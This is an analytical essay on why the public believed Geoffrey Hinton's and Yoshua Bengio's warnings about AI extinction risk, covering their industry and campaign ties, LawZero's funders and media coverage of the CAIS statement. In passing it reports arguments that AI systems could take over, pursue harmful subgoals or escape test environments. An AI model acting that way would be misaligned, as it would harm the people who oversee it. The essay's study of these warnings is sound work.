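Rolling Stone later asked Hinton about both points. He said that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He kept his ranking of the risks, saying that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but that machines that replaced humans as the most intelligent beings would be a more serious threat.

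Hinton's explanation for his silence is plausible, but it also supports Whittaker's complaint, because a researcher with no ties to Google would not have had trusted colleagues on both sides of the dispute. The criticism does less to undermine what he said about extinction, since he could have been late to defend others and still be right about that risk.

The comparison with Gebru also helps explain why people listened to Hinton. If audiences gave most credit to those who had sacrificed most to speak, Gebru should have been easier to believe than Hinton, who left on good terms. She lost a job she had wanted to keep on her own terms and then faced a wave of online harassment, as Thalen recalled in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*. Whittaker's explanation was that people find women's warnings easy to ignore until "the father" repeats them. Hinton's fame and the arrival of ChatGPT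 must also have helped. The two warnings differ in subject, date and speaker, so this case can't show how much each factor mattered, but it does suggest that sacrifice alone does not make people listen.

### Nobel laureate and political critic

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton for research on neural networks that made modern machine learning possible. The prize was not direct evidence that he could forecast what AI will do, but it gave people outside the field an easily understood reason to listen to him. In press interviews that autumn he kept warning that AI systems might "decide to take over". In a book extract in Fortune (June 2026), the journalist Robert Wright contrasted the cheerful advocate of an unfashionable research programme he had interviewed in 1983 with the world-famous "somber sage" of the present.

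He was also becoming openly political. On One Decision he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs. He also suggested that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had really wanted citizens' data to manipulate future elections, though he said this was speculation. The Daily Beast reported that Hinton, then 78, had told CNN that President Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation of AI was "crazy". In June 2026 he told Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that American science was in a dire state because Trump was doing everything he could to undermine it. That October, Common Dreams published an article headlined *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026).

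These remarks show that Hinton is not guarding his words for an employer, but they may lose him Republican listeners. In experiments by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans found scientists with Democratic views less credible. The scientists in the experiments were fictional, and people who already know Hinton may react less strongly. Even so, a Republican who hears him ask for AI regulation in 2026 can attribute the request to his dislike of the president, who opposes regulation. That explanation was not available in May 2023, when Hinton kept mostly to the technology.

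### His ties to companies and campaigns

Hinton kept financial ties to the AI industry after leaving Google. He had invested in Cohere, an AI company run by Aidan Gomez, a former Google intern who helped invent the design behind today's chatbots. Whittaker said that Hinton had money in many AI startups. An investor can benefit from alarm that makes the technology look powerful or draws attention away from harms his companies are causing now. But Gomez told O'Brien that talk of an extinction-level event was "not a productive discourse" and harmed practical policy work, so at least in Cohere's case, Hinton was giving warnings that the company did not want.

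His goodwill towards the companies may have mattered more than the money. In May 2023 he told Tapper that if anyone could work out how to control AI, it would probably be the tech companies. This was an odd thing for a supposed whistleblower to say, and he had praised Google the day before. He may have believed it, since the companies employed many of the people who understood the systems best. After ten years at Google, he may also have come to see the problem as his colleagues did.

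By 2025 he was much less friendly towards AI companies. He told One Decision that companies say they favour regulation but dislike every actual proposal, and that many people inside them play down the risks in public. He made an exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he said really understood the risks and wanted to do something about them. Amprazis (2026) reports in *Ο νονός της AI Geoffrey Hinton λέει πως η ανθρωπότητα ίσως ήταν*, on a Greek technology site, that Hinton attacked Sam Altman and Zuckerberg in November 2026 and warned of an AI "Chernobyl". His independence from the industry therefore seems to have grown well after he left it, though he stayed warmer towards his old employer's AI chief than towards Google's rivals.

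Hinton moved closer to advocacy organizations after leaving Google. While he worked there, he did not sign the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and his only documented link with FLI was his signature on its mild 2015 research letter. He campaigned alone for most of May 2023. He told PBS that he had gone public to bring more money and more creative scientists into the field, which was a campaigner's aim, but he kept rejecting FLI's one demand, a pause.

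His signature on 30 May ended that separation, and he lent his name to further campaigns in later years. He had signed collective appeals before, including one around 2015 that asked the British defence ministry to regulate autonomous weapons. He also came to see public pressure as necessary, saying in 2025 that politicians "will just blow with the wind" and that the public had to counter pressure from big tech companies, as it had with oil companies over climate change. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) described what he did after Google as "a campaign".

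Signing a text is a weak tie to an organization compared with taking a salary or a board seat. Hinton's signature shows that he publicly agreed with the words, but not whether an organization had briefed him first or whether he advised or funded one. Someone who suspected orchestration would ask about those ties.

Hinton's opinions, at least, did not follow FLI's. In July 2025 he still saw no chance that anyone would stop the development of AI. *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (Αρσενίου, 2026) reported in Greece that by November 2026 he was saying humanity might have been better off if nobody had ever developed AI, which went further than the pause letter.

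## Bengio's public turn and his ties to campaigns and governments

Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila when he signed the pause letter, and he still held both posts when he testified to the US Senate in July 2023. He signed the letter on the day newspapers reported it, then explained his reasons in a series of essays on his website. Hinton, by contrast, spoke alone for most of a month before he signed anything. Because Bengio had not resigned, the public lacked that evidence of his sincerity, but they could read his reasoning at length and look for mistakes in it.

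### What he said had changed his mind

The fullest of these essays is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023. On 31 May, the day after CAIS released the extinction statement, a BBC headline had said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He began the essay by writing that he had never said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built a career on doing something useful. Press coverage of Hinton's departure from Google had likewise been more dramatic than Hinton's own account.

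Bengio's research career began in 1986, and for most of it he thought of the work as purely academic. AI was so far from human abilities that he gave no thought to harmful uses. About ten years before the essay, companies began to take over much of the field, and he started to think about its effects on society. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. At that stage he wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Whittaker and Mitchell's complaint that Hinton had skipped over present harms fits Bengio much less well. Lovely, a journalist who interviewed him, presented him as a counterexample to the idea that people who worry about extinction ignore everything else.

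Bengio read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. In the book, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that people might lose control of AI. Bengio followed the argument "intellectually", but it didn't change his plans. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it.

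When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had spent years trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, and had argued in his papers that they lacked some of its ingredients. Then GPT-4 reasoned visibly better, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power, training time and data. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a training method that might close the rest of the gap. For both reasons, he revised his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

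This is the most persuasive part of his account, because GPT-4 was evidence against something he had published. But part of the estimate rests on his hope that his own method would work, and researchers are rarely the best judges of their own methods.

Bengio credited Hinton with the next step, from human-level to superhuman AI. In a talk in Cambridge in May, Hinton had explained that computers can pass on what they learn far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second by Bengio's figure. A machine that matched human intelligence would therefore soon exceed it. Bengio's reasons for signing the pause letter were more practical. Someone could turn a harmless language model to malicious ends with a little extra training, at almost no cost. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals on the internet, had shown how easily a chatbot could become an agent. He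 then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to keep such an agent under control.

Hinton's resignation can't have prompted any of Bengio's early steps, since Bengio signed the pause letter a month before it. But Bengio's argument about control came from Russell, and his argument about speed came from Hinton. Someone who has already heard Russell and Hinton should therefore change their view less on hearing Bengio than on hearing an expert who had read neither. Bengio drew on his own research to add a judgment of how close the technology had come.

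### Why he had not worried sooner

Bengio knew Russell's argument for about four years before acting on it, and much of the essay is about that delay. He wrote that most people want to think of their work as good, so they find it painful to consider that it may be destructive, and they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME in late August that it was like learning you had been building a bomb. He also wrote that he could not stop thinking about his 20-month-old grandson.

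This explanation helps him in debate because it accounts for other researchers' disagreement without reference to the quality of their arguments. A critic could explain his views the same way, by saying that late converts enjoy the drama of conversion. Bengio recognized at least some of this, writing that his own thinking was probably still biased. He objected equally to people who were certain of doom and to people who ridiculed the danger as science fiction.

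He illustrated the point with two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it cautious to assume that it would happen and prepare. Bengio concluded that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers should take precautions before the evidence is complete. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he wrote, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry."

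### FLI and David Krueger

The essay makes Bengio's decision to sign the pause letter look like the result of private reflection. He explained why he signed but did not name FLI, whose research letter he had signed in 2015 and whose staff had consulted him on the text of the new one. He had hardly hidden the connection, since he had appeared with FLI's representatives at a press conference. But someone who knew him only from the essay would have thought he was less involved with the campaign than he was.

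At the end of the essay, Bengio thanked fifteen people, including David Krueger, a former student who had proposed the kind of one-sentence text that became the CAIS statement on extinction risk. Authors usually thank people for comments on a draft. If Krueger did comment, he helped both to start the CAIS statement and to explain Bengio's change of mind. Bengio's essays and the statement came out of some of the same conversations, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence, although such overlap is ordinary in academic life and is not evidence of orchestration.

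### Before the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee with Russell and with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, called them "three true experts", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He introduced Bengio by his discoveries, professorship and institute, but did not mention the two public statements Bengio had signed that spring. He apologized for leaving out Bengio's awards, saying they would take the rest of the afternoon. A press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, likewise called Bengio a professor and one of the "godfathers of AI".

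Amodei faced harder questions from Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, who asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10% sounded broadly correct. Hawley then asked whether Amodei told his model not to help massive companies make a profit. Later Amy Klobuchar asked why researchers needed access to social media companies' data. Bengio answered that many academics had no commercial ties and had a reputation to keep, so they were "not perfect" but a very good yardstick. He was speaking of academics in general, but given Hawley's worry about company money, the answer also suggested that Bengio was a more independent witness than Amodei.

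Bengio asked the senators for licences, independent audits, much more research on safety, and research in secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, on defences against rogue AI. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on this research as on making AI more capable. In his written testimony (Bengio, 2023), he listed dangers from threats to democracy up to the loss of human control over the future.

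Amodei also asked for outside testing and audits, so a senator who distrusted a chief executive could hear some of the same requests from a professor. Bengio quoted Sam Altman's earlier warning to the Senate that the technology could go "terribly wrong". He also suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to adapt, a restriction that would have hurt firms that publish their models and spared firms that sell access to them. His testimony shows how an independent scientist could help a company make its case, whatever the scientist intended, but it doesn't show that he was serving the companies.

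On the day of the hearing, Bengio posted *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, which said that he, Hinton and LeCun now believed human-level AI could come within a few years or a couple of decades. In his spoken statement, he named only himself. The post was about timing, and LeCun did not share Bengio's alarm, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that all three Turing Award winners agreed about the danger.

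Senate leaders later invited Bengio to a forum on AI risk. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, lists him as a University of Montreal professor, among speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the risk from advanced AI, also attended. So officials were prepared to listen to organizations as well as to university scientists.

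### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead a report on scientific knowledge of the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, as Lovely recounts. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

The organizers of an open letter start with a conclusion and look for people who share it, whereas Bengio's team on the International AI Safety Report had a mandate to summarize the evidence without recommending policies. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition and more than 100 to the next. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of a panel that advised the writers. Contributors could ask for changes or ask the writers to record that experts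 disagreed, while people CAIS invited to sign the extinction statement could only accept or refuse a finished sentence.

That makes an alarming passage in the report better evidence than the same passage in a letter. People who signed a letter would probably have done so whether or not the evidence was good. A panel chosen by governments with rival interests is much less likely to let a weak claim through. But the same process limits what the report can support. Bengio's forecast of 5 to 20 years was his own opinion, and a reader who trusts the report for its caution has no reason to trust everything its chair believes.

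A sceptic might also object to Bengio as chair, because he had signed both 2023 statements before taking a job that called for neutrality. The team's wide membership reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because a chair has some influence over what the team treats as the main question.

News coverage credited the report to Bengio personally. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) links to an earlier story whose headline calls the work a "Bengio-led AI safety report". The article is about money for his own nonprofit, but its photo caption says that he chaired the report's second edition, which makes his official role a credential for a private venture.

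### Which came first, the roles or the reputation

Governments trusted Bengio before he raised public alarm about AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and was leading a working group of the Global Partnership on AI by 2020, and Senator Blumenthal cited his scientific work when introducing him. This suggests that his official roles followed from credibility he already had.

But Hinton and LeCun had won the same award, so the award alone doesn't explain why the British government chose Bengio. LeCun worked for Meta, and Hinton had told CNN that he was no expert on regulation. Bengio ran a large institute and had experience of intergovernmental work. By then, eight months after the pause letter, he had also become one of the best-known people warning about AI, partly because of the letter. So FLI, which was gaining respectability from him, may also have helped bring him to officials' attention.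 This is a guess, consistent with the order of events but not confirmed by it.

Bengio's chairmanship showed the public that many governments, which have their own advisers, were content to let him run the inquiry. A prize or petition could not have shown that, and FLI and CAIS had no comparable endorsement. It is unclear whether ordinary people noticed. A pollster could find out by giving two groups the same warning from Bengio and telling only one of them about the report.

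### LawZero and its funders

On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI systems meant to be safe by design. Its main project, Scientist AI, learns to explain the world instead of acting in it, and could check the behaviour of AI agents. LawZero (2025) said it was a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". The table lists backers named in LawZero's announcements.

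| Announced | Backer | Why it bears on independence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Published the pause letter |
| June 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded FLI |
| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Also funded FLI |
| June 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Co-founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google |
| June 2025 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Passes on money from individual donors |
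| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Co-founded by Bill Gates, who also co-founded Microsoft |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Sells the chips that AI companies use |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Make and enforce rules on AI |

LawZero received money from FLI itself, from FLI co-founder Tallinn, and from Open Philanthropy, which also funded FLI. Open Philanthropy's grant records show that in every year from 2017 to 2020 it gave FLI general support, which FLI could spend as it chose. LawZero notes on its home page that some of Tallinn's money came through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so those two names on the launch list may partly represent the same donor. Fortune (2026) described FLI and Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, as "existential-risk funders".

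LawZero's funding can't explain why Bengio changed his mind in 2023, because LawZero began two years later, but it could make it harder for him to change his mind back. He now leads an organization whose purpose depends on the danger being real, and some of its donors gave because they believe it is. Listeners who don't doubt his sincerity may still suspect a knowledge bias.

In the January 2026 interview with Fortune, Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. This fits poorly with the claim that he is paid to spread alarm, but he also heads a nonprofit that is developing the solution and has an interest in promoting it, so the statement is weak evidence about his motives.

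NVIDIA's gift, which LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July, was computing power that LawZero said would be essential for training its models at scale. NVIDIA earns more as AI companies build more, so it is unlikely to welcome a pause. This tie therefore conflicts with the ones to FLI and Tallinn, at least on whether to slow AI development.

By August 2025 LawZero had raised over $35 million, according to its announcement of the Gates grant. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero (2026) gave this figure as a maximum in its headline, but BetaKit's headline omitted that qualification. Bengio later gave the sum as more than $200 million,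 about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

LawZero changed how it describes its independence as its funding changed. At its launch, it promised insulation from market and government pressures. On its current home page, it thanks "government partners" and promises insulation only from market pressures. In a statement quoted by BetaKit, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and help ensure that AI was built "on Canadian terms". A government that pays for national capacity will want visible results. Bengio therefore depends less on the donors behind the campaigns than he did in 2025, and more on two governments whose AI policies he may need to criticize.

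### The call to leave the AI companies

On 8 October 2026 the AI news site Transformer published Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He granted that people inside the companies have more information and resources than anyone outside. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model.

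The week before, Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches that he called very similar to his own. He did not treat this as support, writing that they and Demis Hassabis had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough about it. He rejected the argument that America must get ahead of China, and each company's argument that it alone could be trusted to get there first. Unlike Hinton a year earlier, Bengio made no exception for Hassabis.

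Bengio's letter asking AI company staff to resign is hard to explain if his warnings serve those companies, so it is some of the best evidence of his independence from them. It is weaker evidence of disinterest, because it was also meant to recruit them. He told readers that LawZero answered to no shareholders and had a plan to secure billions more, but that it and similar groups lacked time and "people like you".

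Bengio had also become harsher about his own past. In 2023 he wrote that he had somehow looked the other way. Now he called it "motivated reasoning" and said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them earlier. A researcher at an AI company could hear this as an accusation, but Bengio wrote that he was not judging those who stayed.

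Five days later, he and Hinton joined more than 400 scientists in signing a letter that called for an international body to record cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, told BetaKit that "we drafted this letter" after talking with people in AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). By Lie's account, scientists organized the letter. Bengio had signed so many letters by then that readers could infer little from his signature about who had written another one.

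## How the extinction statement used the scientists' names

The extinction statement started as a university researcher's idea. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote the text, collected the signatures, put Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list and described the statement to the press as a warning from scientists, but many newspapers reported it as a warning from the AI industry.

### A sentence that many people could sign

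The researcher was David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had learned about deep learning in 2012 from Hinton's online lectures and then went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He already feared that AI could cause human extinction, and he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry. Instead he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". For most of his career, he said, researchers treated the subject as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it.

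Krueger told the committee that he "initiated" the statement in 2023. *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, described him as an academic who "helped push for the letter". Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that CAIS was the statement's author. These accounts are consistent if Krueger proposed the statement and CAIS drafted it.

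He suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave reporters the same reason. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would have diluted the message.

The final text has 22 words. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, and whether they wanted a pause, a new regulator or only more research. Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic and Bengio had asked for one, yet both could sign. Because the statement was so broad, readers could infer little from a signature about what the signer believed beyond the sentence itself.

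In its preamble to the statement, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

The difference matters when people keep quiet for fear of standing alone. Suppose ten of the twenty researchers in a department worry about extinction, but each thinks that hardly anyone else does. All ten stay quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. If each of them learned the true number from a private poll, they might still hold back, because they would not know whether their colleagues had seen it too. With a public list of names, they would know that their colleagues could see it as well.

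Hendrycks believed that AI research was in this position. He told Roose that even people in the field wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", and he told the Associated Press that CAIS "had to get people to sort of come out of the closet". Krueger said that scientists were afraid of seeming to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

If Hendrycks and Krueger were right, many signers already believed the statement before CAIS contacted them, and their signatures would be better evidence than those on a coordinated list usually are. But both wanted the statement to succeed, and neither gave reporters figures on how many researchers had been worrying in private.

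Connor Leahy, head of the London AI company Conjecture, said the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC. The list could not support that claim, because several hundred signatures show only that several hundred people will put their names to the concern. LeCun said the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming", according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

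### Whom CAIS asked and whom it put first

Roose reported that CAIS first shared the statement with a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the big AI labs, where some employees signed. If that order is right, scientists saw the text before the companies did, which counts against the idea that the companies commissioned it. However, Roose had interviewed Hendrycks and may have got the order of events from him.

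According to its press release, CAIS confirmed every signature by email or personal contact. This guarded against the kind of false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March. Neither the release nor the first press reports give the number of people CAIS approached, so the number who signed is hard to interpret.

CAIS pointed out in its release that none of Meta's leaders had signed. "We asked many Meta employees to sign", Hendrycks told Reuters, whose report Insurance Journal ran as *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023). Hendrycks also said he had invited Elon Musk and hoped he would sign that week. Musk is not among the first 50 names on a later version of the list, although two co-founders of his company xAI are.

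Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also missing. The Washington Post called their absence notable but did not report whether CAIS had asked them to sign (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, 2023). Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed, as did 38 people at Google DeepMind, about a tenth of the first 350 or so signatories. People at the same company made different choices, which suggests that they were signing for themselves rather than following a plan agreed by the whole industry.

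The statement's web page lists Hinton first, followed by Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. This order suits the aim of creating common knowledge, since a junior researcher who fears ridicule is better protected by the names of Hinton and Bengio than by a long list of strangers. CAIS also labels each signatory as an AI scientist or another notable figure, and Altman has the second label, as do Bill Gates and a congressman.

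But Hassabis and Amodei have the scientist label, presumably because they trained as researchers. So do 29 of the first 50 people on the later version of the list, and CAIS lists 12 of those 29 as working at an AI company such as Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. Hendrycks is another of the 29. The label indicates expertise but not independence, so readers had to check the job titles to see which scientists had no company ties. Even the titles could be slightly misleading. Hinton's entry gives his emeritus post at the University of Toronto but omits his decade at Google, which had ended that month.

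### From the press release to the headlines

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presented the signers as scientists with a conscience. It headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and the first sentence introduced Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners before naming Altman and Hassabis. Further down, CAIS staff quoted Robert Oppenheimer, and Hendrycks called for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.

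The heading was stronger than the statement because it made a claim about the size of the risk. The signers had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a claim about what governments should work on. The Washington Post's headline, which included the phrase "on par with nukes", was also about the size of the risk.

CAIS also made it easy for reporters to lead with the executives. The release's list of notable signatories begins with the chief executives of the top AI labs. Hinton and Bengio come lower down, among "three Turing Award winners". The third is Martin Hellman, who won his for cryptography, though a hurried reporter could have taken the three for the men who shared the 2018 prize.

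*AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which the Center for AI Safety sent out the same day, summarized Bengio's argument that AI systems could turn against people, so reporters could find an argument there as well as names. DW retold this argument at length. A malicious person might give an AI a destructive goal, or a well-meaning person might specify a goal badly. An AI might also adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal, or competition between systems might favour the selfish ones. Most of the reasoning in DW's article was Bengio's, although the headline credited executives.

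Editors chose different headlines for the same text. Reuters opened its report by mentioning executives, "including OpenAI CEO Sam Altman". RTÉ in Ireland ran the report as *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, and The Business Standard in Bangladesh ran it as *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*. The Associated Press report had "experts" in its headline both in the United States and in Outlook India, which ran it as *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Extinction, Experts Say In New Warning*.

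American outlets that wrote their own stories also varied. NPR's report, which MPR News carried as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), did not mention industry until its second paragraph. Fortune's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) named one executive in its headline, and ABC News' *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023) began with business leaders. The table shows whom each report credited with the warning.

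| Report | Country | Headline | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | US | Industry leaders | Industry leaders |
| The Spokesman-Review, from the Washington Post | US | Tech leaders | AI scientists and tech executives |
| Los Angeles Times | US | Prominent AI leaders | Experts |
| Zahn, ABC News | US | AI leaders | Business leaders and public figures |
| Bove, Fortune | US | Sam Altman and other technologists | Technologists, computer science experts and business leaders |
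| MPR News, from NPR | US | Leading experts | AI experts |
| KSL, from the Associated Press | US | Experts | Scientists and tech industry leaders |
| Outlook India, from the Associated Press | India | Experts | Scientists and tech industry leaders |
| BBC | UK | Experts | Experts, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| RTÉ, from Reuters | Ireland | Top AI CEOs and experts | Altman and other executives, joining experts and professors |
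| The Business Standard, from Reuters | Bangladesh | Experts | Altman and other executives, joining experts and professors |
| DW | Germany | Top AI executives | AI researchers, executives, experts and other personalities |
| Vincent, ABC | Australia | Tech world | Center for AI Safety |

None of the 13 headlines contains the word "scientists", although CAIS had put it in the heading of its release. Altman is the only person named in any of them, and five credit only "experts", which can include both professors and chief executives. Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears in an opening sentence, and only Vincent's opening names CAIS. The sample is small, entirely in English and not random, so the exact counts mean little, but the contrast with the release is clear.

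Most of the stories name Hinton further down. Roose, DW, the BBC and Reuters name both Hinton and Bengio. The Associated Press, NPR, Vincent and the Los Angeles Times name Hinton but leave out Bengio, although he was second on the list. The Washington Post story, as printed in The Spokesman-Review, mentions neither.

These nine stories also contain no new comment from either man on the statement. Reporters reused Hinton's comments from earlier in May. The scientists' names were on the statement, but Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, did most of the explaining, giving interviews or emailing answers to several of the newsrooms.

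Bengio also spoke to the BBC separately, and the coverage of that interview was quite different. Business Post's *‘I feel lost’*, an Irish story based on it, opens with Bengio and his proposals, including ethical training for people who work on AI, and mentions the CAIS letter afterwards as background. Bengio later objected to the word "lost", but the journalist had treated him as a speaker with his own views to report, rather than as a name on a list.

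### What the executives' signatures added and cost

Warnings about AI were no longer new by the end of May. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called the statement "yet another warning", and Hinton had been giving interviews for four weeks. The signatures of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were new. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) pointed out under its headline how seldom entrepreneurs warn that their products could wipe out humanity. Roose likewise wrote that industry leaders were in an "unusual position". The rarity of such warnings is probably why so many editors led with the executives.

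It was hard to tell whether the executives who signed were speaking against their own interest, as executives seem to be when they call their own products dangerous. The statement's brevity helped CAIS bring many experts together, but it also let executives sign without agreeing to stop or pay for anything, so they gave up very little. The Associated Press noted that when FLI called for a pause in March, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected the idea.

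On the day the statement was released, before most readers had heard of CAIS, The Washington Post reported sceptics' view that companies profit when people think AI is more powerful than it is. The sceptics also argued that talk of distant risks can help companies get ahead of rules on present ones. Hendrycks replied in an email that the danger was underemphasized and that people should not conclude the technology was overhyped.

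Altman's actions that month made the suspicion easy to believe. He had asked the Senate for regulation and supported licences for the makers of the largest AI models. The week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, then backed down within days. A reader could reasonably conclude that he supported only the kind of regulation he preferred.

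The letter came out in a week when American and European officials were meeting in Sweden and expected to discuss AI regulation. Reuters wrote that the letter "coincided with" the meeting. DW, which drew on Reuters and other agencies, wrote that it came out "to coincide with" the meeting, which implies that CAIS chose the date for that reason. DW's article contains no evidence of this.

CAIS could have published only the scientists' names and let the executives make their own announcement. The statement would probably have received less coverage, but a reader looking for a selfish motive would have found less evidence of one. Hinton's interviews at the start of May show that one scientist could attract coverage without any executives, although his departure from Google was a bigger event than signing a one-sentence statement.

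Many people on the list had no obvious stake in AI companies. Bill McKibben, who had written one of the first popular books on global warming, told the Associated Press that it would be smart to think AI through, given how little people had done about early climate warnings. McKibben was not an AI scientist, and Altman, who knew the technology from inside, was not independent of the industry. Bengio and the other university AI professors on the list had both expertise and distance from the companies, as Hinton now largely did. Someone who read only that "industry leaders" had issued a warning would not have known that these scientists had signed, so their names could not have made that reader less suspicious of CAIS.

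### The responses in London and Washington

Besides sharing the statement online, Rishi Sunak told reporters that the government was "looking very carefully at this", the BBC reported. He first stressed the benefits of AI, saying it had helped paralysed people to walk and discovered new antibiotics. He then acknowledged that people would be concerned by "the reports" of existential risk and said he wanted to reassure them.

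In those remarks Sunak did not mention Hinton, Bengio or CAIS. When he spoke about safety measures, he mentioned the chief executives of major AI companies, whom he had met the week before to discuss what rules they needed. He may have mentioned them only to point to something he had already done. But the companies evidently had his attention before the statement came out, so his response is poor evidence that the scientists' names persuaded him.

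The White House had changed its tone since the spring. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) describes a briefing shortly after the pause letter, where the president's press secretary laughed when a Fox News reporter asked whether AI development meant that "literally everyone on Earth will die". When a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement two months later, she answered seriously. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said its risks had to be reduced before anyone could seize its opportunities. Like Sunak's post, her answer did not credit the scientists, the companies or CAIS.

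CAIS contrasted the earlier laughter with the Biden administration's new plan for AI research, which called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). But the White House had published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. By then, officials had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and Hinton had been warning the public for three weeks, so any of the four could have contributed to the change.

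## What surveys and experiments show about public belief

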